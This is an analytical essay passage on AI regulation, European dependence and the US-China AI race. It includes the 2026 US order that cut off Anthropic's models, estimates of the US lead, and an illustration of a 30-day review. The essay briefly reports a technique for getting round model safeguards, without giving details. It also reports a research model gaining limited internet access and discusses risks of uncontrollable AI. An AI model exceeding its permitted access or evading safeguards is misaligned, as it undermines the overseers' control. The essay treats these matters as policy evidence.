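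The most important disagreement is over how far to trust the American government. Supporters of faster AI development and supporters of controls both rely on it to use AI, or power over AI, responsibly. Schaake used to see it as Europe's main partner but now also sees it as a source of danger. Someone who trusts it more than she does could accept much of her case for regulation and still reject her case for European independence.

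In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance, a limit that Schaake might well support. But at the Brookings webinar she objected to companies having "enormous discretion" over what counts as risky, including in war. Her wider position implies that lawmakers should set such limits, so that they do not depend on what a company accepts or a defence secretary demands.

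Europe also has some power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States needs Dutch help to keep those machines from China. Schaake said in 2023 that how forcefully the United States sought such help had caused quite a bit of frustration, and she wondered how long American political capital would last. But the EU has little authority over defence. As she pointed out, this is why the AI Act excludes military uses and leaves those decisions to each member state.

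### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed the order to the press, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own employees who were not American citizens. The company decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

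Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would get similar help from other companies' models, which faced no such order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos 5 became available again on 30 June to approved US government organisations and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, and that Fable 5 returned the next day with stronger safeguards.

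Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. The European Commission began assessing the effect on European users, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that it objected to discriminatory treatment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for less dependence on foreign technology, according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

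The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more cautious reading. It noted that Americans had lost the models too, and thought the government had probably been trying to deal with a safety problem. On this account, officials used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. These controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, but a way around a model's safeguards works for both. AI Frontiers also thought Europe was not much worse off in the short term.

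The order was an obvious setback for anyone who puts speed first. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought it would help China by persuading many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Supporters of controls could take some encouragement from it, since the government had acted on a possible danger and the model came back with better safeguards. But the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The bills now before Congress could create such a process.

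Schaake does not appear to have commented publicly on the cut-off. A single letter from Washington took a service away from Europeans within hours, which bears out her warning about dependence. The cut-off also complicates her argument for public authority over companies. The US government overruled a powerful company, as she thinks governments should be able to do, but it did not explain itself properly. In that respect it looked more like China as she described it in 2023, where the Communist Party can restrict companies as it sees fit, than like Europe, where she said officials follow the letter of the law.

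European regulation could not have kept the models running. Europe would have needed comparable models of its own or a firm agreement with Washington. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that the United States cannot promise its allies that it will never cut them off, but can set clear rules for when it would, and eventually put those rules into law. Such rules would meet Schaake's demand that governments act within known limits, but Europe would still depend on a foreign government to follow them.

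## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead

The race argument depends partly on questions of fact, including whether rules slow developers, how large the American lead is, and whether China limits its own developers. Schaake's examples mostly concern the effect of rules on innovation. The other evidence comes from people who study China, test models or estimate the cost of regulation.

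### What earlier rules did to innovation

Schaake likes to use cars as an example. She told GZERO Media that sustainability goals had led to electric cars, and Bethany McLean found the passages on the car industry in *The Tech Coup* convincing. On McLean's podcast, Schaake used airbags to argue that outsiders should check AI companies' claims, since nobody takes a car company's word that its airbags are safe.

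Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also uses electric cars as an example, crediting California's zero-emission mandate with helping to create Tesla. But he says environmental standards created the Chinese company BYD too. Rules can encourage a new industry without keeping the lead in it at home. The mandate also created demand for electric cars, whereas a safety test does not create demand for a more powerful model.

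Rob Atkinson, who runs a think tank funded partly by companies that Schaake criticises, wrote in his review for the New York Journal of Books that she denies that regulation has costs. He also wrote that she ignores "multiple studies from European academics" showing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, harmed start-ups. The first complaint does not fit her interviews, since she told GZERO Media that innovation "may have to suffer a little bit" for the common good. The second complaint is stronger, although Atkinson named no study.

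*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, fits his description. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. They then modelled the market with and without the law, and estimated that it reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Other changes in the store at the time may explain some of the fall.

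*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in European and American start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States. This result covers only the first months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

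These are large effects, and Schaake's case would be stronger if she discussed them. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including tiny ones that cannot easily afford a lawyer, while the main American bills on frontier AI cover a few very large developers.

Luigi Zingales made a broader objection on Chicago Booth Review's podcast, that precaution had made Europe fall behind. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that digital rules cost companies money but thinks Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets matter far more. These causes are hard to separate by comparing two continents, so Europe's record does not settle whether precaution held it back.

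A rule's effects depend heavily on its design. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and firms in the scheme raised 15% more funding, according to a study that Abiri cites. In the United States, the typical review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law reformed the process, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. But Abiri also cites the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hurt small banks most.

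### What frontier safety rules would cost

Chris Meserole, not Schaake, gave the "false dichotomy" reply at the 2023 Brookings webinar. He added that trustworthy AI would help the United States win allies against China's model of governance, but he didn't estimate how much of the American lead regulation would take away. A delay of a few months also mattered less then than it would now, because the conventional view, according to fellow panellist Samm Sacks, put China two to three years behind.

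Most published estimates of the cost of regulation concern ordinary AI products. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a high-risk AI system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with its draft AI Act, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with Atkinson's think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Critics replied that it had applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely. Both estimates came before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for judging the cost to frontier developers.

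A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford auditors and lawyers. Delay is a more serious problem, because the company can't earn money from the model or gain users for it while waiting for approval.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that it and many other leading developers already did most of what the bill required. If so, the law adds little to their burden, but it may not make them much safer either. American companies have released several generations of stronger models since the law took effect. A law that required approval before release could be far more burdensome.

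### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the US lead range from about three to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind. A week earlier, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

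Other estimates mostly fall between these two. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

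Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to harder, mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The smaller estimates may therefore make Chinese models look better than they are.

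However, Chinese developers have also surprised people who were confident of a large lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. But the lead depends on the skill being tested. British and American government testers found the same model "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

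Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones. That is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The figures also cover only models that testers can use. American companies have not released some of their strongest models, so their real lead is probably longer.

Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Even so, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. Abiri attributes this to the falling cost of training, the open publication of research and models, and researchers moving between companies and countries.

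Some Chinese progress depends on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would slow down too if they rely heavily on distillation, because they would have less to copy, but they would catch up if they rely mostly on their own work.

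### A worked illustration: a 30-day review

The effect of a review depends heavily on whether developers can keep working during it. Suppose American developers are 90 days ahead, both countries improve at the same speed, and only American models need a 30-day review before release. Under one version of the rule, the developer must stop all work during the review, while under the other it can train its next model as officials test the finished one. The table shows the lead in released models under each version.

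| | All work stops | Training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 90 days | 90 days |
| After one review | 60 days | 60 days |
| After two reviews | 30 days | 60 days |
| After three reviews | 0 days | 60 days |

If all work stops during each 30-day review, the next model also starts late, so the delays add up. A company that released three major models a year would lose its whole 90-day lead in a year. If training continues during reviews, every model comes out 30 days late, but the delay does not grow. The developer's lead in released models falls to 60 days, while its lead in what it has built internally stays at 90. The internal lead matters most to people who think the danger lies in China reaching AGI first, while the lead in released models matters more to companies competing for customers.

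In practice, a review that delayed a model's release could slow the next model a little, because developers learn from customers. A company could shorten the delay by giving officials access while it was still running its own tests. The delay could also hold back Chinese companies waiting to distil the model.

The voluntary review in Trump's executive order is closer to the second version. If companies had waited the full 90 days in the original draft after finishing a model, the United States would have lost its whole lead in released models, but not its lead in training. The 30 days in the final order match the illustration.

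OpenAI has tried something closer to the first version. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

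These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for days or weeks, fix a problem and remain competitive. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model one point behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further it would have got without stopping. OpenAI also paused alone, so other American developers could keep the national lead. And it chose when to pause and for how long, which a company facing a compulsory review could not do. The pauses are good evidence against the claim that any delay is fatal, but they do not show how a rule for the whole industry would affect the American lead.

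### Whether China holds back

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, before the EU or the United States had a comparable law in force. Companies that offer it to the public must register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Samm Sacks said at the Brookings webinar that the rules also contain provisions on privacy, consent and discrimination that would be familiar in Washington or Europe.

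Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while they completed its security assessment. Supporters of the race argument worry about much shorter delays. Once companies knew what paperwork to submit, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

Beijing also worries about slowing its companies down. Officials dropped a general licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that developers could not have met from the 2023 draft. The final rules cover only services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model for research without following them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

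China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, shows the same mixture of support and control. It mentions AI for the first time, promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In December 2025, regulators also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a reminder to users after two hours of continuous use. Chinese developers therefore work under rules, though none of these measures amounts to a pause on frontier development.

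Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found it unusual for a company to describe so frankly how it had reduced a model's abilities before publishing the weights.

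This was a modest sacrifice. The previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. Anyone with the published weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. Still, the company accepted a worse score on a test that rivals could have used against it. That is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers will never give up capability for safety, but it does not show that they would match an American slowdown.

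ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China were both expressing concern about the dangers of AI, even as China narrowed the American lead. An agreement between them would answer Catalini's question about why China would wait, but neither has made a binding promise to slow down.

### Whether there is only one race

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that China cared much less than Silicon Valley about building AI that surpasses humans, and much more about using the technology it already had. That month China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to get AI agents and smart devices to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. A few months earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to emphasise applications.

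If this view is right, a month's delay at the frontier would matter less than price and ease of use. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than one of Anthropic's best models, and companies and governments can run it on their own computers. The United States could therefore fail to achieve David Sacks's goal of having the world run on American technology even if it passed no safety laws.

But the two goals overlap. Better models are easier to put to use, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is trying to build AGI. The Chinese government may care most about using AI in factories and hospitals while some Chinese companies try to build the most advanced models.

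Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks both countries lose if they compete by removing rules. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation". Deregulation makes strategic sense, he says, only if the lead it buys will last, if rules slow developers, and if being first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away. He rejects all three assumptions. Because rivals catch up within months, he argues, a country that gives up oversight for speed accepts lasting risks for a temporary advantage.

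The risks he has in mind grow over time. In the near term, weak rules make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons that once only a few state laboratories could make. In the long run, companies racing to build AGI could release systems that nobody can control. Americans harmed in any of these ways would benefit little from the model having come from an American company.

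Abiri is most convincing on dangers that a country creates for itself. American rules can stop an American company from releasing an unsafe model, whatever China does, but a Chinese company could still publish the weights of an equally dangerous one a few months later. The delay would give defenders time to prepare.

His claim that leads do not last is also less certain than he suggests. Chinese developers have caught up quickly so far, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. If the leading model helps its owner build the next one much faster, a three-month lead could grow instead of shrinking. People who expect this have the best reason to worry about a delay of even 30 days. They also have a strong reason to want testing, since a model that can speed up its own development would be especially hard to correct after a mistake.
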